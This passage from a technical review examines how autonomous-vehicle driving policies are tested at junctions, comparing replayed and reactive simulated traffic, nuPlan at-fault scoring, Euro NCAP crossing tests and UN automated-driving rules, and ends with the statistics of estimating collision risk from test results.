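"Reachability" can also mean a much narrower guarantee. Fisac and colleagues use reachability analysis to bound how far the quadcopter can stray from its planned path, for example because of wind. That bound is proven for the worst case, but their safety claim about the person is still a probability under the model. Wang and colleagues use set-based checks for cars that might be hidden behind buildings or parked vehicles.

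### Switching between a rule-based and a learned planner

A vehicle can also have two planners and switch between them. Distelzweig and colleagues built BehaviorBench and a hybrid planner, PDM+PPO, which combines the rule-based PDM-Closed with a policy trained by self-play reinforcement learning. Because that policy wasn't trained by imitation, the hybrid's results show how switching works but not how well it would make up for an imitation policy's mistakes.

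At each step, the hybrid forecasts the other cars' motion over the next 4 seconds, assuming constant velocity, and scores 15 rule-based proposals with different target speeds. If any proposal scores above zero, the hybrid follows the one with the highest score. If all of them would collide, leave the road or make no progress, it instead simulates the learned policy's eight most probable actions for 1 second each against the same forecast and executes the one with the highest score.

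The learned policy is thus the fallback for the rules, the reverse of how a safety filter usually works. The learned policy is often used to get a stuck vehicle moving. The table shows results for the 1,000 interactive scenes. In each pair, the first figure is for IDM traffic and the second is for replay.

| Planner | At-fault collisions (%) | Goal reached (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 1.7 → 3.1 | 24.8 → 21.2 | 24.0 → 20.6 |
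| Self-play PPO | 4.0 → 21.2 | 80.2 → 63.7 | 46.7 → 38.8 |
| PDM+PPO | 0.5 → 14.6 | 66.7 → 57.3 | 48.5 → 41.7 |

The hybrid scored higher than both of its parts in every kind of traffic tested except self-play traffic, where it was 0.2 points behind the learned policy. It had the fewest at-fault collisions among IDM cars, but almost five times as many as PDM-Closed alone among replayed cars. Compared with PDM-Closed, it gained about three extra arrivals for each extra at-fault collision, a trade-off that would be unacceptable on a real road.

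Part of the reason may be that the hybrid simulates only one second when it checks the learned policy's actions. A vehicle at 10 m/s covers 10 m in that second but needs 12.5 m to stop at 4 m/s², even with no response time, so an action can pass the check and still commit the vehicle to a collision. The forecast also assumes constant velocity, while replayed cars turn and change speed.

On the interactive scenes, the average score gradually fell when the simulation of the learned policy's actions ran for more than 1 second. Distelzweig and colleagues attribute this to the forecast, which leaves out other cars' reactions and so makes the planner too cautious. That average includes seven kinds of reactive traffic and only one kind of replay. For a driver who really does hold his speed, the longer forecast would be more accurate.

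### Delay, blocked junctions and rear-end collisions

If the ego vehicle brakes unless the other driver has clearly started to yield, it will often brake unnecessarily. In the earlier example, 10 of every 100 drivers ignore the ego vehicle, and 45 intend to yield but haven't started braking at the decision point. The ego vehicle would brake for all 55. It can release the brakes once a driver who intends to yield slows down, but braking unnecessarily still delays it.

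Wang and colleagues measured a similar trade-off by comparing their learned policy with two fixed ones. The steady policy always approaches as if it will stop, while the fast one brakes later in case the way is clear. Each cell gives the average speed and how often the vehicle had to brake hard.

| Setting | Steady approach | Fast approach | Learned choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junctions with a fairly clear view | 6.2 m/s, 5.0% | 6.9 m/s, 17.1% | 6.7 m/s, 9.7% |
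| Junction with a badly blocked view | 5.3 m/s, 2.5% | 5.9 m/s, 30.3% | 5.7 m/s, 7.3% |
| Roundabouts | 5.4 m/s, 0.8% | 5.7 m/s, 24.2% | 5.5 m/s, 4.0% |

The steady approach was only about 4% to 10% slower than the fast one and braked hard far less often. That slowdown seems acceptable if one driver in ten might not yield, although these speeds include driving after the junction and come from traffic that mostly followed the rules.

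Caution is a bigger problem when it keeps the vehicle from proceeding at all. Where buildings hide the crossing road, the ego vehicle may never see far enough from the stop line to satisfy the RSS conditions. In that case, Wang and colleagues let it creep forward at about 1 m/s, into the conflict zone if necessary, and consider this compatible with RSS. At that speed it can stop almost immediately, but it would take 10 seconds to cross the zone, and it depends on others to avoid it until it has crossed. Two cautious drivers can also block each other. In BehaviorBench's interactive scenes, PDM-Closed reached its goal in 35% of runs among aggressive drivers but only 17% among cautious ones.

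Hard braking also endangers the car behind. Suppose a driver follows the ego vehicle at 10 m/s, takes 1 second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the ego vehicle brakes at 4 m/s², the driver needs a gap of 5.8 m. If it brakes at 7.1 m/s² because it detected the crossing car late, they need 11.3 m. A car following 10 m behind would hit the ego vehicle only in the second case.

The benchmarks give only indirect evidence about this risk. In BehaviorBench, a cautious version of the self-play policy collided slightly more often than the normal version when driving among IDM cars. Distelzweig and colleagues attribute this to hesitation in dense traffic. But the at-fault figures leave out most collisions from behind, so a check that prevents crossing collisions by braking late and hard could look safer in these figures than it would be on the road.

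## What tests with non-reactive drivers can show before deployment

At-fault rules exclude most collisions in which a replayed car hits the policy's car from behind, because many of them couldn't happen on a real road, where drivers react. Crossing collisions may be unrealistic for the same reason, but at-fault rules handle them less well. Before deployment, a developer therefore has to work out which collisions with non-reactive cars are evidence against the policy, and what those collisions imply about real traffic.

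### Two collisions with a car that does not react

Suppose a recording shows a human driver approaching a junction at 10 m/s and stopping at the line, with the car behind stopping 2 m from his bumper. In replay, the ego vehicle brakes at the same rate but starts one second earlier, so it stops 10 m short of the line. The replayed follower still drives to its recorded stopping place, so it hits the ego vehicle. Braking only 0.2 seconds early would close the 2 m gap. The collision is an artefact of the replay, since an attentive driver behind the ego vehicle would have braked earlier too.

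Suppose a driver on the crossing road runs a red light at 10 m/s. He has noticed neither the light nor the ego vehicle, so a simulated car that holds its speed is a fair model of him. In the earlier stopping example, an ego vehicle at 10 m/s needed 17.5 m to stop. If it had a clear view of him from 30 m away and still hit him, the policy failed, even though he broke the law. If a building hid him until the ego vehicle was 12 m from the conflict zone, firm braking could not stop it in time, but the policy may still have failed if it should have approached more slowly.

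A collision with a non-reactive car is evidence against the policy if a real driver could plausibly have moved as the simulated car did, given where the ego vehicle was, and if the ego vehicle could have avoided the collision using the information it had. A developer can check the second condition by running the same scene with a simple reference planner that brakes as soon as the crossing car comes into view. If the reference planner also collides, the collision may be unavoidable at that approach speed.

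Many replayed junctions fall between these two examples. Suppose the recorded human crossed and a waiting driver then pulled out behind him. If the ego vehicle crosses a second later than the human did, the replayed car still pulls out at the recorded time and hits it. A real driver would usually have seen the ego vehicle and waited, but occasionally one is looking the other way. The collision therefore can't be used to estimate how often the policy would crash, but it is still a valid test of whether the policy watches a car that might pull out.

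The first nuPlan paper, *NuPlan* (2021), already cited earlier work in which the vast majority of interventions in closed-loop simulation happened because the other cars didn't react, for example when they drove into the ego vehicle.

### At-fault scoring works better in a queue than at a junction

nuPlan penalises only at-fault collisions because most of the other road users don't react, as Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, explain. Their list of at-fault cases includes one that matters a great deal here, in which something hits the ego vehicle's side while it is in an intersection. A replayed car that drives into the side of a moving ego vehicle at a junction therefore counts against the policy, whoever had priority.

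| Collision | At fault in nuPlan? | When the verdict misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed car runs into the back of the ego vehicle | No | The ego vehicle braked hard for no reason |
| Ego vehicle's front hits a crossing car | Yes | The car pulled out because the recorded human was somewhere else |
| Crossing car hits the side of the moving ego vehicle | Yes | A real driver would have waited |
| Crossing car hits an ego vehicle that has stopped in the junction | No | The policy halted in the other driver's path |
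| Ego vehicle hits a car that appears suddenly | Yes | The recording car's sensors hadn't yet detected it |

The fourth row uses the exemption that Karnchanachari and colleagues describe for a stopped ego vehicle. A policy that stops in the middle of the junction, as the behaviour-cloned vehicle did in one of Mehta and colleagues' runs, would not be penalised for a collision.

Dauner and colleagues acknowledge the limit in the last row. The planner receives only the objects that the recording car detected at the time, so a car can appear right in front of an ego vehicle that has taken a different path. Their hybrid planner had an at-fault collision rate of about 2%, so a few such artefacts could account for a large share of the remaining collisions. The problem grows as planners improve.

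*TreeIRL* (2025), which uses replay to test a planner based on tree search, counts a collision as at fault if the ego vehicle could have avoided it by slowing down. It treats collisions from behind mainly as a sign of poor progress or driving unlike a human's, rather than of danger. This is sensible for lane following, which is what *TreeIRL* tests. At a crossing, though, slowing down can cause a collision that holding speed would have avoided, and this definition would tend to miss it.

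None of these rules refers to traffic lights or priority. A developer who wants to know whether the policy obeyed the right of way has to record that separately, along with whether it could have avoided the crash.

### How replay and learned traffic respond to an unexpected ego vehicle

Reactive traffic would remove many of these artefacts if it reacted properly. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether it does by reversing the usual arrangement, evaluating the simulated traffic and making the ego vehicle the fixed part of the test.

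The tests use 2,636 eight-second scenes built from nuPlan, in which the ego vehicle does something other than what the human driver did. Candidate paths came from running Diffusion Planner 16 times per scene, without its route information and with extra randomness. Paths that were too close to the recording, left the road, broke physical limits or put no pressure on other cars were discarded, and the rest were checked by hand. In 937 scenes the ego vehicle keeps roughly to the human's path but at a different speed, in 900 it is shifted sideways, and in 799 it heads in another direction, for example by taking a different turn.

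At least one replayed car collided with the ego vehicle in 83% of these scenes, and in 98% a collision was at some point less than half a second away. Zhang and colleagues selected the scenes to have this effect, so the figures don't describe ordinary replay tests. But they do show that a replayed scene is of little use as a test once the policy makes a different choice from the human driver when other cars are nearby.

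The researchers then let six learned models drive the surrounding cars, updating their plans twice a second. MTR is a motion-forecasting network, and CTG and VBD are diffusion models. The other three are SMART and two models of the same type, CATK and TrajTok. The table's second column counts cars at fault for hitting the ego vehicle. The third column gives the same count when the model also drives the ego vehicle, as in most earlier benchmarks.

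| Traffic | Cars hitting the ego vehicle, per 100 scenes | Same, when the model also drives the ego vehicle | Average distance from recorded paths (m) | Steps with acceleration or braking above 6 m/s² (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 98.3 | – | – | 0.2 |
| MTR | 14.6 | 7.8 | 2.55 | 0.6 |
| CTG | 62.0 | 25.3 | 1.94 | 10.9 |
| VBD | 22.8 | 8.2 | 1.16 | 0.0 |
| SMART | 14.2 | 1.3 | 0.80 | 9.7 |
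| CATK | 14.3 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 10.3 |
| TrajTok | 14.1 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 3.2 |

All six models did better than replay, and the best removed about 86% of the collisions. But the three models that seemed nearly perfect when they drove every car had 11 to 15 times as many collisions when something else drove the ego vehicle.

### Why realistic motion does not guarantee realistic reactions

The distances in the table come from tests in which the model drives every car, including the ego vehicle. They measure how closely the simulated traffic matches the recording, which is a common meaning of "realistic". MTR matched the recording least closely of the six models, but it had less than a quarter as many collisions as CTG when the ego vehicle departed from the recording. CATK is SMART with further training, which made its motion more realistic but its reactions very slightly worse.

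When a model drives every car, its predictions about the ego vehicle come true because it also controls that vehicle. If it predicts that the ego vehicle will wait, the ego vehicle waits, and the model can safely send a crossing car through. If the ego vehicle is controlled independently, the prediction may be wrong, and the crossing car may already be moving.

A second reason is the training data. Each recorded scene happened only once, so a model can fit it well by learning where cars tend to go in such scenes without learning how they would respond if the ego vehicle acted differently. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the ego vehicle joins a main road from a ramp earlier than the human did. When TrajTok controls the car behind, it brakes in time. Under CATK, the car brakes too little and collides, and under CTG it continues almost as recorded. The simulated drivers are also imitation-learned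 policies, and in this example they are affected by the same covariate shift as the policies they are meant to test.

A simulated driver who can brake harder than a real one may avoid a collision that a real driver wouldn't, which would make the policy look safer than it is. SMART's cars exceeded 6 m/s² in nearly a tenth of all steps, compared with 0.2% for recorded cars, though Zhang and colleagues don't report whether these steps coincided with near misses. VBD's cars almost never broke the limits, but they hit the ego vehicle more often than SMART's did.

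More frequent replanning generally helped because it gave the traffic model earlier information about what the ego vehicle was doing, but for some models the extra updates also let errors build up. A developer can therefore change a policy's collision rate by changing how often the simulated traffic replans.

The benchmark probably exaggerates how often such collisions would occur in a normal test, because its ego vehicle follows a fixed path and never brakes for other traffic, so the simulated cars have to do all the avoiding. If one test in ten were as demanding for the simulated cars as these scenes, about 1.4 cars would wrongly hit the ego vehicle per 100 tests, even with the best models. That is close to the at-fault rate of a good nuPlan planner, so a developer would still have to examine the collisions individually.

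### Independent planners in AutoWorld's traffic

*AutoWorld* (Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart, 2026) provides a second measurement, in which the ego vehicle does respond. The paper's traffic model, also called AutoWorld, uses the recording car's laser scans to predict how the occupied space around it will change, then generates movements for each car. The paper compares the model with Nexus, an earlier diffusion model, on nuPlan. In one test each model drove every car, and in two others a rule-based or a learned planner drove the ego vehicle.

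| Who drives the ego vehicle | AutoWorld: collisions (%) | Nexus: collisions (%) | AutoWorld: time off the road (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The traffic model | 8.1 | 27.2 | 5.9 |
| Rule-based planner | 10.5 | 34.5 | 12.7 |
| Learned planner | 13.1 | 38.3 | 13.3 |

The collision figures in the second and third rows include only collisions between the ego vehicle and another road user. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues give a single collision rate for the first row without this split, so the increase is approximate. They conclude that AutoWorld remains robust with an independent planner. It did much better than Nexus, but its simulated cars spent more than twice as much time off the road as before.

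The increase in collisions is much smaller than in ReactSim-Bench. A planner that brakes for other cars should prevent some collisions that a fixed path would cause, and Pourkeshavarz and colleagues didn't select scenes in which the ego vehicle departs from the recording. Their collision rates also don't show which car was at fault. The learned planner may have had more collisions because it drove worse or because it was harder for the other cars to predict.

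AutoWorld updates its simulated cars' movements once a second. Between updates, each car is a non-reactive driver, so a car labeled "reactive" may still react too late at a crossing. One would have to measure its reaction time, for instance by making the ego vehicle pull out at different distances and recording when the other car starts to brake.

### What fixed behaviour is good for

Learned traffic may unexpectedly fail to react, so it can be useful to test with cars whose behaviour the developer knows exactly. If two versions of a policy each meet the same 200 crossing cars, every difference in the results comes from the policy. In reactive traffic, one version might do better only because a simulated driver happened to brake for it. Non-reactive cars also take almost no compute to simulate, since they don't need a network to determine their next move.

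Tests with non-reactive drivers are, above all, demanding, because the other cars hold their speed and only the policy can act to avoid a collision. The tests are likely to expose a policy that relies on other drivers to brake, as Fu and colleagues suspected of the policy they trained among IDM cars.

A policy can pass tests with non-reactive drivers by never entering the junction. These tests also can't show how the policy affects other people, such as by making them brake hard or hesitate. And a policy that has met the same crossing car in hundreds of development runs may have learned that car's timing instead of learning to watch for it.

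A developer could address the first weakness by running each approach twice, once with a driver who holds his speed and once with one who gives way. The two drivers should behave identically until the second starts to brake, so that the policy can't tell them apart before then. The policy should avoid the driver who holds his speed and cross within a reasonable time in front of the one who brakes. Varying the speeds, distances and sight lines would make it harder for the policy to learn the timing.

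Testers can also make the other driver hostile. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues can steer one of AutoWorld's cars towards the ego vehicle, and the steered car caused a collision in 42% of runs. This finds weaknesses efficiently, but a car that adjusts its course to hit the ego vehicle is a different danger from a driver who hasn't seen it, so we can infer very little about ordinary roads from the collision rate.

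### Cars on preset paths in Euro NCAP's junction tests

Physical tests on closed tracks already use non-reactive targets. The *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) describes the junction tests of Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars. In the crossing test, the car under test drives straight across a junction while a dummy car approaches on a perpendicular path, from a side the laboratory picks at random. The dummy accelerates to a steady speed and keeps to the centre of its lane. In the turning test, the car under test turns across the path of an oncoming dummy that also holds a constant speed.

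The laboratory times the two vehicles so that they would collide "assuming no system reaction". In the crossing test, their arrival times at the collision point must be within about 0.1 s of the plan, or 1.4 m of travel at 50 km/h. The crossing tests cover 33 combinations of speeds between 20 and 80 km/h. In the standard versions, which account for 6 of the 7.5 points for car-to-car crossings, three parked vehicles partly hide the approaching car.

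This resembles the red-light example, but it mainly tests automatic emergency braking. The laboratory prescribes the approach speed, and the system is meant to intervene when a collision is likely. A driving policy chooses its own approach speed, which can spoil the timing. Suppose both vehicles should reach the collision point in 3.5 s at 50 km/h. If the policy slows to 45 km/h, it arrives 0.4 s late. By then the dummy is 5.4 m past that point, more than the length of a small car, and the policy passes the test without having reacted to anything.

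To test a policy in the same way, the laboratory would have to adjust the dummy's speed to the policy's approach until some late point, then hold that speed constant. The dummy would be non-reactive only after that point. This seems a fair model of a driver who happens to arrive at the worst moment and doesn't look.

The same scenarios can also run in simulation. WISE Lab's *EURO NCAP Crash Avoidance Scenarios* provides simulated versions based on the previous edition of the protocol. It also includes scenarios from a 2026 study of public crash videos that adapts the intersection tests to North America. Scenarios drawn from crash videos help with the first condition above because someone actually drove that way, but they don't show how often people do.

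### What the UN rules ask of a simulation

The United Nations' rules for automated driving take a different approach. On June 24, 2026, the UN forum that sets vehicle regulations adopted its first international regulation for driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulations, lists it as UN Regulation 185, which covers passenger vehicles, goods vehicles and some light vehicles.

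The regulation centres on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk, rather than on a fixed list of crossing tests. The co-chair of the group behind the draft said when presenting it in March 2026 that it relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring after deployment than on strict test methods and pass marks, according to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs. A companion set of global rules requires manufacturers to combine virtual, track and real-world testing (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

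Manufacturers must also show that their tests are credible. UN News (2026) reports that test environments, including virtual tools, must meet strict credibility criteria. The draft regulation applied this requirement to simulation software, track tests and road tests, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Detailed guidance on what counts as evidence was still a draft in the spring, with a revised version due at a working-party session in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

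Under this kind of rule, the manufacturer has to justify its choice between reactive and non-reactive traffic for each claim it makes. To support a claim that a vehicle can brake for a red-light runner, the simulator must model brakes, sensors and timing accurately, but it does not need a detailed model of the other driver. The manufacturer needs evidence that simulated drivers respond to the ego vehicle as people would if it claims that the vehicle can negotiate a busy junction without blocking it.

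The second kind of evidence is easy to overstate. In *Enhance SIL Simulation Through Driver Behaviour Modeling at Unprotected Left-Turn Scenario*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that most commercial simulators leave out interaction between vehicles at left turns without a dedicated signal. Their model first uses both cars' speeds, accelerations and distances to the point where their paths cross to estimate whether a driver will go or yield. A driver who yields then follows the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) as if a car were stopped at that point, while one who goes follows an imaginary car that crosses freely.

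This fixes the main gap in plain IDM, which has no rule for who goes first. The researchers fitted the model to recordings from one junction in Shanghai. They checked it by comparing the highest accelerations of left-turning cars in simulation and in reality. The distributions were similar, both with a mean of 0.59 m/s², and the researchers describe the traffic as highly authentic. But simulated drivers could match this distribution while yielding to the wrong cars, and the researchers did not test how they respond to an unusual ego vehicle.

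The model's simulated drivers consider only cars within 25 m. In the earlier example with two cars at 10 m/s, the ego vehicle is at most about 15 m from the conflict zone when the cars come within 25 m of each other, but it needs 17.5 m to stop. The simulated driver would therefore start deciding whether to yield only after the ego vehicle could no longer stop before the conflict zone.

Whether a planner reaches a given pass mark would also depend on the traffic model. Even the recorded human path scores much higher among Peng and colleagues' learned cars than among IDM cars, so a manufacturer could turn a planner's fail into a pass by changing the traffic model.

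### From test results to a risk estimate

A test with a driver who never reacts measures the risk of a collision given that the driver doesn't react. To estimate the overall risk, a developer has to combine it with the risk among other drivers and with how common each kind is. Count as an encounter any approach on which two cars would collide if neither adjusted. Let $p$ be the share of encounters in which the other driver doesn't respond, $q_n$ the policy's collision risk in those encounters and $q_r$ its risk in the rest. The overall risk per encounter is then

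$$R = p\,q_n + (1-p)\,q_r$$

The following numbers are invented. If 0.5% of drivers don't respond, and the policy collides with 25% of them but with only 0.01% of the others, then

$$R = 0.005 \times 0.25 + 0.995 \times 0.0001 = 0.00125 + 0.0001 = 0.00135$$

or about 1.35 collisions per 1,000 encounters. Drivers who don't respond are one in 200 but account for about 93% of the collisions. Halving the policy's risk with them would cut the total by 46%, while halving its risk with everyone else would cut it by less than 4%.

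Neither kind of test gives the right overall risk on its own, although each measures its own part of the problem correctly. A simulator with only unresponsive drivers would show a risk of 25%, about 185 times too high, which would make the policy look unusable. A simulator in which every driver responds would show 0.01%, more than 13 times too low, and the policy would look safe.

The result depends heavily on $p$. If only 0.05% of drivers fail to respond, total collisions fall to about 0.22 per 1,000, and the share involving those drivers falls to 56%. The policy's test results are the same in both cases.

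### No collisions in 100 trials

A clean result also leaves more room for risk than it seems to. If each trial independently has a collision probability $q$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ trials is $(1-q)^n$. The highest rate that a clean result doesn't rule out at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a policy completes 100 trials without a collision, the 95% upper confidence bound on its collision rate is 2.95%. A policy that hits one unresponsive driver in 34 would still complete all 100 trials without a collision about 5% of the time. To rule out a rate above 0.1% at the same confidence level, a developer needs about 3,000 trials without a collision.

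Whether trials expose a dangerous policy depends as much on the drivers in them as on the number of trials. If 100 trials draw drivers at random from the invented mixture above, there is a 61% chance that none of the drivers is unresponsive, and an 87% chance that the dangerous policy completes all 100 without a collision. If the trials contain only unresponsive drivers, the policy has a 0.3% chance of completing 20 without a collision. This is the strongest statistical argument for testing with non-reactive drivers, provided that the developer then multiplies the measured collision rate by the proportion of drivers who are unresponsive.

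The formula assumes independent trials. If the policy and the crossing car are both deterministic, running the same scene 100 times counts as one trial. The 33 successes on Euro NCAP's grid of crossing speeds are not a random sample of real crossings, and even if they were, they would be consistent with a collision rate as high as 8.7%.

### What real intersections can add

The value of $p$ is usually unknown, and crash statistics alone aren't enough to estimate it. Liu and colleagues cite figures showing that over 40% of collisions and 20% of deaths occur at intersections. That is a good reason to test there, but we can't tell from these figures how many drivers failed to respond without anyone being hurt.

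Recordings of ordinary traffic come closer. Wang and colleagues found RSS violations in 17.1% of German crossings, but that figure would be a poor estimate of $p$, since a driver who squeezes through a small gap may be watching the other car very carefully. A better estimate would start from encounters in which the cars were on course to collide and count how often the driver who should have yielded made no adjustment. Even this count is uncertain, because if the driver with priority brakes first, one can't tell whether the other would eventually have yielded.

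Rates of red-light running need similar care. Suppose a camera finds one red-light runner per 1,000 vehicles, but nine in ten enter just after the light has changed, before any crossing traffic has moved. Then only one vehicle in 10,000 creates the situation in the test. The developer would also need to convert the rate per vehicle into a rate per encounter, and rates may differ greatly between junctions.

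Crash records from driverless fleets measure real collisions with real drivers, which no simulation can do. But they describe the whole vehicle, including any run-time safeguards that stop or replace the learned policy's actions. Records showing collisions in 1.25% of encounters with unresponsive drivers could come from a policy that fails that often by itself, or from one that fails in 25% of encounters while a separate braking system catches 95% of the failures.

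A low crash rate at intersections may partly reflect routes with good visibility, cautious speed limits set by the operator, or other drivers who braked in time, so it doesn't show that imitation learning alone taught the vehicle to handle drivers who don't yield. Crash records leave out the encounters that ended well, so they can't be used to count the unresponsive drivers the fleet met.

An operator with full driving logs could answer the question more directly. For every encounter in which another driver failed to yield, it could compare the policy's proposed action with the vehicle's actual one, then simulate the proposed action against the other car's recorded path. Replay suits these cases because a driver who never noticed the vehicle would probably have driven the same way whatever the vehicle did. The UN rules may make such data more common, since they require vehicles to record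 safety-relevant performance and manufacturers to report critical occurrences. But crash counts alone won't distinguish the policy's performance from the effect of its safeguards.
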